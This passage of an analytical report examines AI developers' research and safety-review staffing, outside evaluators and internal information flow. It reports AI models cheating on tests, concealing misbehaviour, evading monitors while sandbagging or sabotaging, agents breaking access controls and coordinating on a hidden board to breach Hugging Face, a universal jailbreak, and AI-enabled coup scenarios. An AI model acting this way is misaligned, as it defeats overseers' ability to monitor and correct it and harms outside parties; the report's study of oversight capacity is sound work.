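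Training a frontier model can also take three months or more. If a developer spends three months preparing a model and three months training it, agents that eliminated the preparation time would only double the number of models it could train in a year. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, or by training more efficiently.

Useful ideas may also get harder to find, which would limit progress. Chan and colleagues describe this with r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, a better model amounts to a larger workforce. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because that workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty, and slows if r is below 1. Studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extended below 1. The estimates also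 came from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from that growth instead.

The evidence on computing is similarly mixed. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of whether labour can replace chips depend on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

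### Why the laboratories keep hiring

Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, and OpenAI reportedly planned to add thousands of people that year, even though agents were doing more and more of the work at both companies.

One explanation is that most of the new staff do other jobs. Epoch AI's job-posting data partly support this. In March 2026, research was a small share of openings at both companies, while sales was the largest category and had grown quickly.

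But a smaller share of openings can still mean more jobs. The share of Anthropic's openings outside sales fell from 83% to 69% in a year, but their number would have stayed the same if total openings had grown by just 20%. The company's headcount was growing about 2.7-fold a year. On the assumptions used earlier to estimate its core model team, its research staff at least nearly doubled between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

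A second explanation is that agents make a good researcher more valuable. In the 40-hour example, a team of 20 could do its old work with 14 people, or keep all 20 and do almost 50% more. The second option is more attractive to a developer racing competitors, especially one that spends much more on computing than on staff. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. That would be surprising, since the company's headcount had grown at least as fast in 2024, but headcount is a poor measure of how good the new researchers were.

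The postings are consistent with this explanation, because both companies were still advertising research jobs, but they don't prove it. A company would also advertise research jobs if it was replacing people who had left or needed more staff until better agents arrived.

The data are also too old to show how the newest agents affect hiring. They describe early March 2026, when AI completed only 1% of Anthropic's R&D work under high-level supervision. A better test would use Epoch AI's daily archive of postings to compare the number of research openings in early March with the number after August, when AI's share had reached 26%. If agents are replacing researchers, research openings should fall while sales openings keep growing. If agents make researchers more valuable, research openings should not fall, and perhaps more of them will be for senior people.

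### The work that becomes scarce

When agents can write code and run experiments cheaply, a developer needs relatively more people who can choose problems, check results and take responsibility for them. Choosing matters because computing power is limited. If agents propose 1,000 experiments and the developer can run only 100, someone has to reject 900. AI may also help choose experiments, given its success at predicting which ideas will work, but people still have to decide what the model is for and which risks are acceptable.

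Agents can quickly produce more results than researchers can check. Suppose 20 researchers each have 20 hours a week for checking, and a careful check takes two hours. They can check 200 results a week. If agents produce 1,000, the researchers must leave 800 unchecked or spend only 24 minutes on each result. If 2% of results contain a serious mistake, about 16 of the 800 unchecked results would contain one each week. Reviewers also can't always rely on an agent's summary of its work, because the agent may have hidden a failure.

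Something similar has happened in ordinary software development. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Ars Technica described a study in October 2026 in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved. The developers produced more code but no more finished software.

Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but Chan and colleagues point out that using them reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem. A checker built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. In one practical arrangement, AI examines every result, people check a random sample, and people also fully check any result that changes the final training run. The random sample shows how often the AI checker misses something. Checking 50 of the 1,000 results in the example would take 100 hours a week, leaving time for 150 full checks.

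Someone also has to be responsible for each important result and able to explain why they accepted it. Their approval means little if they had only 24 minutes to review the experiment and didn't understand it. A manager can set the number of agents by how much work the staff can properly supervise, and add more only when staff are keeping up with the checks.

The supply of such people could shrink. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Junior researchers have usually gained that expertise by writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed, work that agents are taking over. A developer that stops hiring juniors because agents are cheaper may save money this year but have too few capable reviewers in a few years. It can reduce that risk by having newer staff repeat some of the agents'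 experiments themselves and compare the results.

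## How many people safety review takes

A researcher may need two hours to check one agent's experiment. Checking a whole model for danger takes a team days or weeks, and parts of the work need skills that few people have. To tell whether it has enough safety staff, a developer needs to know how many it has, how much work a review involves, who can do each part, and how often it plans to release a model.

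### The jobs in a review

Staff begin a safety review by deciding who might misuse the model, how it might do harm by itself, and which of these possibilities to test. If they leave out a threat, the rest of the review won't cover it. The K2 Team, for instance, did not examine help with biological weapons, so its models' high refusal rates in chat are no evidence about that danger. Choosing the threats takes only a few days, but it requires people who know which step in making a weapon stops most amateurs.

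Engineers then build the tests and the sealed environments for testing agents. Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, says the company dropped two older sets of prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. Much of this work is ordinary software engineering, but it has to be repeated for every generation of models.

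Evaluators next try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model may fail a test because its tools are poor, because the prompt is unclear, or because it is holding back. Staff give it better tools and more attempts, and sometimes train it on the dangerous task to see what a determined attacker could get from it. Developers sometimes skip this training. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model gave a result from such training only for the older GPT-4o. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-5.5 in this way. It had tested a version without the usual refusals, and considered that enough for a model whose parameters it keeps private.

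Expert red-teamers attack the model as a skilled misuser would. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied. A tester who knew little about computer security might have missed the method or failed to recognise a dangerous answer.

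Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a score doesn't show how the model earned it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR was estimating how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

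Judging results takes the rarest mix of skills. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Additional junior staff could have run more tests, but that might not have settled the question.

The last job is the report, which also needs checking. OpenAI misconfigured GPT-6 Astra's evaluation on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and had to correct the scores 19 days after publishing them.

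The table divides an imaginary review of 180 person-days among these jobs. A person-day is one person's work for one day.

| Job | Person-days | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | 10 | Rare: specialists in the danger concerned |
| Building tests | 40 | Mostly engineers, with advice from specialists |
| Drawing out full ability | 35 | Rare: researchers who know the model's training |
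| Expert red-teaming | 35 | Rare: experienced attackers and scientists |
| Reading transcripts | 30 | Trained staff, with specialists for hard cases |
| Judging results | 15 | Rare: senior people who know the field and the tests |
| Writing the report | 15 | Anyone who worked on the review |

The division is a guess, and a real review of a frontier model may be several times larger. On these figures, more than half of the work needs rare expertise.

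### From person-days to a team

Twelve reviewers need 15 working days to complete a review that takes 180 person-days. If the planned release date leaves only 10 days, they can complete 120 person-days of work. The developer must then use 18 reviewers, delay the release, or leave out a third of the review.

The effect of cutting a third of the review depends on which third is cut. A developer could drop nearly all the elicitation and transcript reading, 65 person-days in the table, and still publish a score for every test. The report would look complete, but its scores could be far too high or far too low. A board member who wants to know what a short review left out should ask how the team spent its time, as well as which tests it ran.

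A team of twelve also rarely has all twelve people reviewing full time. If each person spends a fifth of the week on meetings, hiring and older models, the same review takes almost 19 days. A shortage of specialists can delay it further. If 20 of the red-teaming days need a biologist and the developer has only one, the review takes at least 20 working days however many engineers join it, and a second biologist would save more time than ten more engineers.

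Late hiring helps a safety review as little as it helps a software project. Suppose six people join on the first day of the 10-day review. Each needs three days to learn the tests and takes up half of a colleague's time during those days. The six add 42 person-days of work but take nine from their colleagues, so the team completes 153 of the 180 person-days. If they join halfway through, they add 12 person-days and still take nine, for a net gain of three.

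Frequent releases draw on the same reviewers. At 220 working days each, 12 reviewers have 2,640 person-days a year, enough for 14 full reviews if they do nothing else. If they spend half their time building new tests, monitoring released models and handling incidents, they can complete seven.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, then added an appendix on two further models to its system card on the 22nd and another on a set of always-on agents on the 29th. If each of the three additions needed only 60 person-days, a team of 12 would have been busy for 15 of the 17 working days between the first date and the last. It would have had almost no time to learn from Astra's release or prepare for the next model.

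### Safety staff at the main developers

In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many full-time equivalents worked on technical safety, with each person counted once, under their main team. It also asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, from longer-term research. Five companies answered, and only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people working on product safety.

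The best-known figure for the American and British laboratories comes from a newspaper column, Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as roughly 373 full-time staff focused on making AI safe, out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It lists about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

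| Developer | Safety staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200, by Olson's count | "Safety", undefined. The company names its teams but gives no number |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | About 170 together, by subtraction | The same undefined category. Neither gave the survey a number |
| xAI | Two or three, as reported | Undefined. xAI did not answer the survey |
| Z.ai | 10 or more | Technical staff working on product safety |
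| Meta | No number given | The company names two teams |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No number given | None answered the survey |

These figures are too imprecise to rank companies by. The column's counting method is not public, and including or excluding any one of alignment research, red-teaming, content moderation or policy could change a company's total severalfold. OpenAI and Anthropic both count interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) as safety work, but someone who does it may never take part in a release review.

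The percentage of staff who work on safety review depends on how many other people the company employs. OpenAI's 200 would be about 4.4% of the roughly 4,500 staff it had in March 2026. If it then hired thousands of salespeople, that share would fall even if no reviewer left. Denain and Hutcheson's count of job postings doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't separate safety roles from other research openings.

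The number of reviewers is useful only when combined with the time they spent. If a quarter of OpenAI's 200 people worked on one release for ten working days, they would spend 500 person-days on it. An outsider can ask a developer how many person-days its last review took and how many of those came from people qualified to judge the most serious threat.

### Teams that shrank, closed or never formed

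OpenAI has lost safety teams more than once. In August 2024, as researchers working on advanced AI were leaving the company, a former employee told Fortune (2024) that people focused mainly on safety and preparedness were "increasingly marginalized". Several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, thought the danger of advanced AI was overhyped, according to the same article. People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how many safety reviewers are enough.

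OpenAI dissolved another team in 2026 and called the change a "routine reorganization", according to *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, from Intelligibberish, an anonymous blog that is openly hostile to the company. That explanation could be true, since a company can close a team and move its members to groups that do the same work. But it can also keep the work in name and leave nobody with time for it. Anyone judging a reorganisation can check who did each of the seven jobs in a review before the change and who does it now.

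In its July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and pointed to large gaps in the company's tests for dangerous abilities. It gave xAI a failing grade and lowered its rank from fourth to seventh.

Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 to speed up decisions. By mid-2026 it listed two safety teams, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, and another for AI security. The panel moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, partly because Meta's published safety framework had become more detailed. This suggests Meta's safety work has grown, but the amount can't be determined without staff numbers.

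### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". All three articles repeat the Financial Times's reporting, so they don't confirm one another.

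OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness, according to the newspaper's text as reproduced by Goldbach (2025). When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities.

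Published access times for outside testers allow a partial check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects them from developers' and testers' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the search and spot-checked the results.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates |
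| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The Financial Times's account fits the six and seven days that METR had for o1-preview and GPT-4.5. But METR had two or three weeks for o3, which was released days after the story, and three weeks for GPT-5. These times have varied without a steady trend since late 2024. They cover only disclosed cases, and we can infer little from them about how long developers' own staff spent on their tests.

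If AISI had put six people on Claude Opus 4.6 for all three working days, they would have had 18 person-days, a tenth of the imaginary review. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, first received a version of the model 12 days before launch. It declined to formally assess the model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Declining was more informative than publishing a result based on too little testing, but it left the review without Apollo's evidence.

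The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had before a release. Only two companies' answers appear, and both chose "more than two weeks", the option below "more than three weeks".

Testers may also receive a different model from the one that users get. In the 2025 story, a former OpenAI employee criticised the company for testing earlier versions of its models, and OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests and had not mentioned them in the model's summary card. Small changes usually make little difference, but checking this takes time, and there is no time left for it if testing is scheduled to end on release day.

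When testing starts matters as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had begun using it widely. By September, OpenAI had added its own alignment tests, which an Astra model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. Those tests add a deadline before the public release, so the same reviewers have to be ready earlier.

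### What AI can take over

AI systems already do a good part of the testing. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write jailbreaks and prompt injections, and it trains its models against them. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that used hidden malicious instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. These attacks now succeed about once in 480 attempts on average, compared with once in 27 before. At that rate, people testing by hand would find few of the remaining weaknesses.

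The savings in reading are larger. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra and flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. At five minutes per task, reading them all would have taken more than 560 person-days, three times the total for the hypothetical review.

Automated tests can also miss problems. An attacker trained on known methods may overlook a new one, so in some tests OpenAI had a second attacker, which played no part in Astra's training, write half of the prompts. The tested model can also evade detection. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. Astra's written reasoning was also less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, which makes it less useful to human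 and AI reviewers.

The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents. But it warned that if later models show far fewer problems, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that an outsider can't rule this out without deep access to the company's systems.

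The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how much work automation saves. If AI does half of the test building, two thirds of the transcript reading and 15 of the 35 days of red-teaming, people do 55 fewer person-days of work. If they then spend 10 person-days checking the AI's work, the review falls from 180 person-days to 135, and 12 reviewers finish in just over 11 working days instead of 15. OpenAI's claim that automation shortened its reviews is plausible by this estimate, but a cut from months to days would need much more than this kind of automation. People still have to choose the threats and judge the results, and AI helps least with those tasks.

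Automation also creates some work. OpenAI's monitors page a person who can stop a task, so the company needs people on call. If the monitors flag one task in 200 and each flag takes 20 minutes to investigate, 54,000 tasks produce 270 flags and about 11 person-days of work.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules come closest to a public standard for staffing a review. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

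Under the Code, a company's management must oversee the resources given to the people responsible for serious risks, including staff, money, information and computing power. Teams that test models must have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. A member might have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have designed a widely used test, or have worked in a relevant field for three years.

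Testers should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, engineers to fix faults in the tests, and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and testing methods, but does not set it as a fixed minimum. Several tests can run during the same period. Nine people could complete the imaginary review in 20 days, half as many as a 10-day review would need. AISI had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's 20.

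The Code calls for "adequate staffing" but does not specify a number. A developer that uses independent evaluators may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough people. This flexibility suits a field with few settled methods, but it leaves a regulator with little to measure. A regulator could ask for person-days by job and compare them across companies.

Elicitation is the most demanding part. Under the Code, testers should be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it. The Code's security provisions describe a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months. Ten people trying to misuse a model for three months would put in about 600 person-days, more than three times the total for the imaginary review. A developer has advantages, including full access to the model, but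 it must examine several threats in the same few weeks.

Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, except in two cases. The first is when a model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already passed a full review. The second is when a developer searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Smaller companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help.

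Incidents can pull reviewers away at short notice. A company has five days to send its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The people who can explain what happened are often busy with the next review, so a staffing plan needs some slack.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators compete with developers for staff. The leaders of the Code's drafting, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu, described AISI as the model for government recruiting. AISI has its own head-hunters, who have travelled to California to meet candidates. It hires technical staff quickly, pays them far more than is usual in government, and has recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The drafting leaders warned that if the EU's AI Office recruited in the usual way, many of the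 best candidates would go to bodies like AISI instead.

| Body | Main role | Evidence on its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests models for the government and enforces no regulation | Recruits from leading developers at higher pay |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models for the government | Had one week each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| EU AI Office | Checks developers' compliance with the AI Act | Expected to oversee 5 to 15 companies |
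| METR | Tests models as an independent nonprofit | Spent three weeks on GPT-5 and eleven at Anthropic in 2026 |

Total headcount is a poor way to compare the four because the AI Office also needs lawyers and inspectors. The number of companies it oversees is a better guide to its staffing needs. If ten companies each release four models a year, reading and questioning the 40 safety reports, at 20 person-days each, would occupy about four people full time. Running its own review of every model, at 180 person-days each, would take 33 people, or 16 to 49 across the expected range in the number of companies.

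Developers often need the same evaluators at once. METR, for example, tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 for releases in June 2026. When two launches fall in the same month, an evaluator has to split its staff between them.

Evaluators also need the developer's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times it had caused concern in the British government. The model did have some outside testing. Anthropic says METR's findings agreed with its own judgment on automated AI research, which is a different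 danger from the cyberattacks AISI works on.

Developers can limit what outside evaluators publish, however many evaluators there are. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so the public should not treat the test as formal oversight.

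### Where more reviewers could come from

The consulting industry is one possible source of staff. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people there could do technical research on machine learning, the field behind language models. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning consulting, with about 3.3 million employees between them. They then used keyword filters and language models to classify employees' online profiles. Their central estimate was 1,121 capable researchers, about one in every 2,900 employees, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

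That would be a large addition to the few hundred safety staff in Olson's count, but the estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on later statistical corrections. The classifier wrongly accepted about 7% of the unqualified people in its validation set. At that error rate, a simple count would include more than 240,000 unqualified people. The same method estimated that Anthropic had nine researchers among 2,000 employees, a figure Schons and colleagues themselves call implausible.

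They also invited 97 firms to take a three-day trial, which involved adding a method for removing knowledge from a model to existing research code. Twenty firms applied and eight completed it. Three scored above 90%, two more received a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Most of the firms approached were not among the 403, so the trial is stronger evidence that capable firms exist than of the pool's size. AI agents built on two 2025 models scored only 30–40% on the same task, but current models are much stronger.

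Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. Firms in the trial charged between $45 and $350 an hour, and two took part for free. At those rates, the 60 person-days missing from the 10-day review would cost roughly $22,000 to $168,000, which is a small sum for a large developer. Arranging contracts and secure access to an unreleased model would take longer than arranging the money, so a developer would have to choose its firms well before it needed them.

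Even the strongest firms wanted someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and direct the work. Consultants could therefore build tests, run experiments and read transcripts, but a developer would still need its own specialists to choose which threats to test for and judge the results.

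## Keeping staff informed about the models and the company

Specialists need to know how the company's models have been behaving to choose the right threats to test. If a researcher sees an agent break its rules in May, the people reviewing the next model in July need to hear about it. A developer with plenty of good staff can still make bad decisions if what the staff know doesn't reach the person deciding.

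### What situational awareness means

An AI developer's staff need to know what the models can do and what the company is doing with them, including whether colleagues already use a model that the public hasn't seen. This kind of knowledge is usually called situational awareness. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided it into three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A pilot may read the fuel gauge correctly without realising that the tank is leaking, or may know about the leak but misjudge how far the plane can still fly.

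OpenAI had trouble at all three levels in 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of which it did not discover or disclose until months after they happened. In one case from June, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Such a record helps only if a person or a reliable monitor reads it, and the automated grader checking the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour.

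Staff can also notice something without understanding it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents that had improvised a message board to leave notes for one another. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems.

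Anticipating what the next model will be able to do is even harder. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, as saying that "model capabilities have grown faster than we expected". If a company underestimates its next model, it will build tests and barriers for a weaker one.

The term "situational awareness" has two other meanings in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it as the title of a series of essays in 2024. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, had situational awareness, by which he meant that they saw how quickly AI would advance. His meaning is mainly about anticipating progress, so someone could share his forecast and still know nothing about what their employer's newest model did last week.

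Researchers also use the term "situational awareness" for models that know they are models and can tell, for example, when someone is testing them. Such a model may behave well only during tests, which makes it harder for staff to know how it will behave elsewhere.

### How size works in both directions

Members of a small team can easily keep each other informed. People who share a room hear about a strange result over lunch, and the person who changed the training data is probably at the next desk. But a small team has few people to spare for investigating problems. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. At 20 minutes each, even 20,000 incidents would take more than 830 person-days. A team of ten would need about 83 working days, with nobody free to work on the model.

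A large developer can assign specialists to such work, but what they learn may stay in their group. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in the software that hosted the board. The leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

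The security team rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July agents had set up a new board, and within days had used it to share what they needed to enter Hugging Face's systems. The earlier observation might have led the leaders to keep the evaluations stopped. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response and, according to Axios, admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

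If each of three hand-overs between groups preserves 80% of the important details, about half reach the last person. The person writing the first report also has to guess which details will matter to someone in a different job. For example, an engineer repairing an outage wants to know which account caused it, while an alignment researcher wants to know why agents were writing to each other.

### What fast growth does to shared knowledge

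Growth makes this harder because newcomers don't know what happened before they arrived. On the filing figures relayed by EconoTimes, Anthropic went from roughly 940 employees to about 5,300 in 21 months. Even if nobody left, the share who joined during that time is:

(5,300 − 940) ÷ 5,300 = 82%

That is a minimum if we ignore former employees who returned. If 15% of the original staff left each year, about 710 of them would remain, and 87% of the staff would be newcomers. If the staff grew steadily and nobody left, half would have been there for less than eight and a half months, and more than a fifth for less than three months.

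The 82% figure covers the whole company, which hired many salespeople. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate Anthropic's core model team, between half and three quarters of the company's research staff were newcomers. A regulator worried about how well people understand the models should ask how long research staff have worked there, because the company-wide figure probably exaggerates the problem.

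Training newcomers also takes up colleagues' time, as Brooks warned. At a steady rate of growth, about 420 people would have joined Anthropic in September 2026. If each needed 20 hours of a colleague's time in the first month, teaching them would have occupied more than 50 people full time. A developer that skips this training saves money at first, but its new staff may treat a warning sign as normal because they have never seen the system work properly.

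Long service doesn't guarantee awareness. People who have seen a hundred harmless alerts may dismiss the next one, while a newcomer asks about it. Long tenure is therefore a reason to ask people what they know.

### How to check what people know

A manager can record four dates for every serious incident: when it happened, when someone first noticed it, when the person with authority to stop the work understood it, and when affected outsiders heard about it. In the Hugging Face case, the first message on the board dates from 12 May, and a team noticed the activity about two weeks later. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the breach until 20 July, roughly eight weeks after the team noticed. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but the longer one came after someone had seen the behaviour.

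The manager can also ask ten people from different groups what the strongest internal model can do, what it last did wrong, and who can stop it. If the safety staff know the answers but the people who run the evaluations don't, hiring more safety staff won't help much.

A one-hour weekly briefing for 1,000 researchers takes as many hours as 25 full-time employees work. A written incident log that takes ten minutes a week to read uses about as much time as four employees, but people may skip it, and it gives them no chance to ask questions. A developer could use the log for routine cases and brief the affected groups in person about anything serious.

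In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a reporting process that lets any employee flag suspected misbehaviour for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin report that the company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who loses an argument over disclosure can take it to senior leaders.

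Such a process can get a report past a manager who doesn't see its importance. It works only if staff know enough to recognise a case worth reporting and believe that reporting it won't harm them. Restrictions on what staff may know can make such cases harder to recognise, and dismissals can make staff doubt that reporting is safe.

### The case for telling fewer people

Companies restrict knowledge of advanced models mainly to prevent theft and leaks. Anyone who knows how a new model works could sell the information, mention it to a friend at a rival company, or have their account hacked by a spy. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already locking down their technical operations.

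In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had further tightened security after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models. Under a practice called "tenting", only people cleared for a sensitive project could learn about it. During the development of o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept some of its technology on computers without a network connection, controlled entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scans, and blocked unapproved connections to the internet.

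The strength of this case depends on what a thief could do with the model. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thought theft of the company's technology would probably not do great harm to society, though it might help a bad actor "down the road", The Star reported. Models have improved a lot since then. A model that can break into other companies' systems would be far more useful to a criminal or a hostile government.

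Aschenbrenner also wanted much tighter security. He wrote an internal memo on protecting OpenAI's models and methods from espionage, particularly by China, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. By his account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI's human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and has said that the concerns he raised were not the reason. The episode shows that the two aims can conflict even for someone who favours secrecy, because the board can't fix a security problem if nobody is allowed to tell it about the problem.

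### The case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, argued that a company might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and tell only a small group. AGI here means AI that can do any mental work at least as well as the best people. Kokotajlo argued that few experts could then look for mistakes in the company's safety plan, and that the people with the most to lose would have no say.

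He objects partly to the number of people involved and partly to who gets chosen. Leaders who pick a small group may pick people who already agree with them. If the group is also racing a competitor, its members have a reason to read ambiguous results favourably. An outsider with no stake in the launch might not read them that way, but outsiders can't comment on a model whose existence is secret.

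Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider a more extreme danger, that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. People trying to take over a country have usually needed help from soldiers, officials and others who could refuse. AI systems that do this work could remove that check. The paper describes three ways this might happen: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, someone could build hidden loyalties into a model, or a small group could have exclusive access to a model's most powerful abilities.

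An executive at an AI company who wants to misuse a model today needs help from engineers, who may object or tell someone. If agents replace most of the engineers and only a few people know what the model can do, there may be nobody left to object. This scenario is hypothetical and is not evidence that any current developer plans it, but it gives boards a reason to count how many people would have to cooperate before someone could misuse the strongest model.

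Employees who know about their company's upcoming models can also act together. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Staff who had heard nothing about the company's next models would have had little basis for deciding whether to sign.

### Sharing knowledge without sharing the model

The two sides agree on the need for strong information security, which Davidson and colleagues recommend because a thief or a disloyal employee could tamper with a model. They object to a few people having exclusive use of a model's abilities, but not to a few people holding its weights, the parameters needed to copy and run it.

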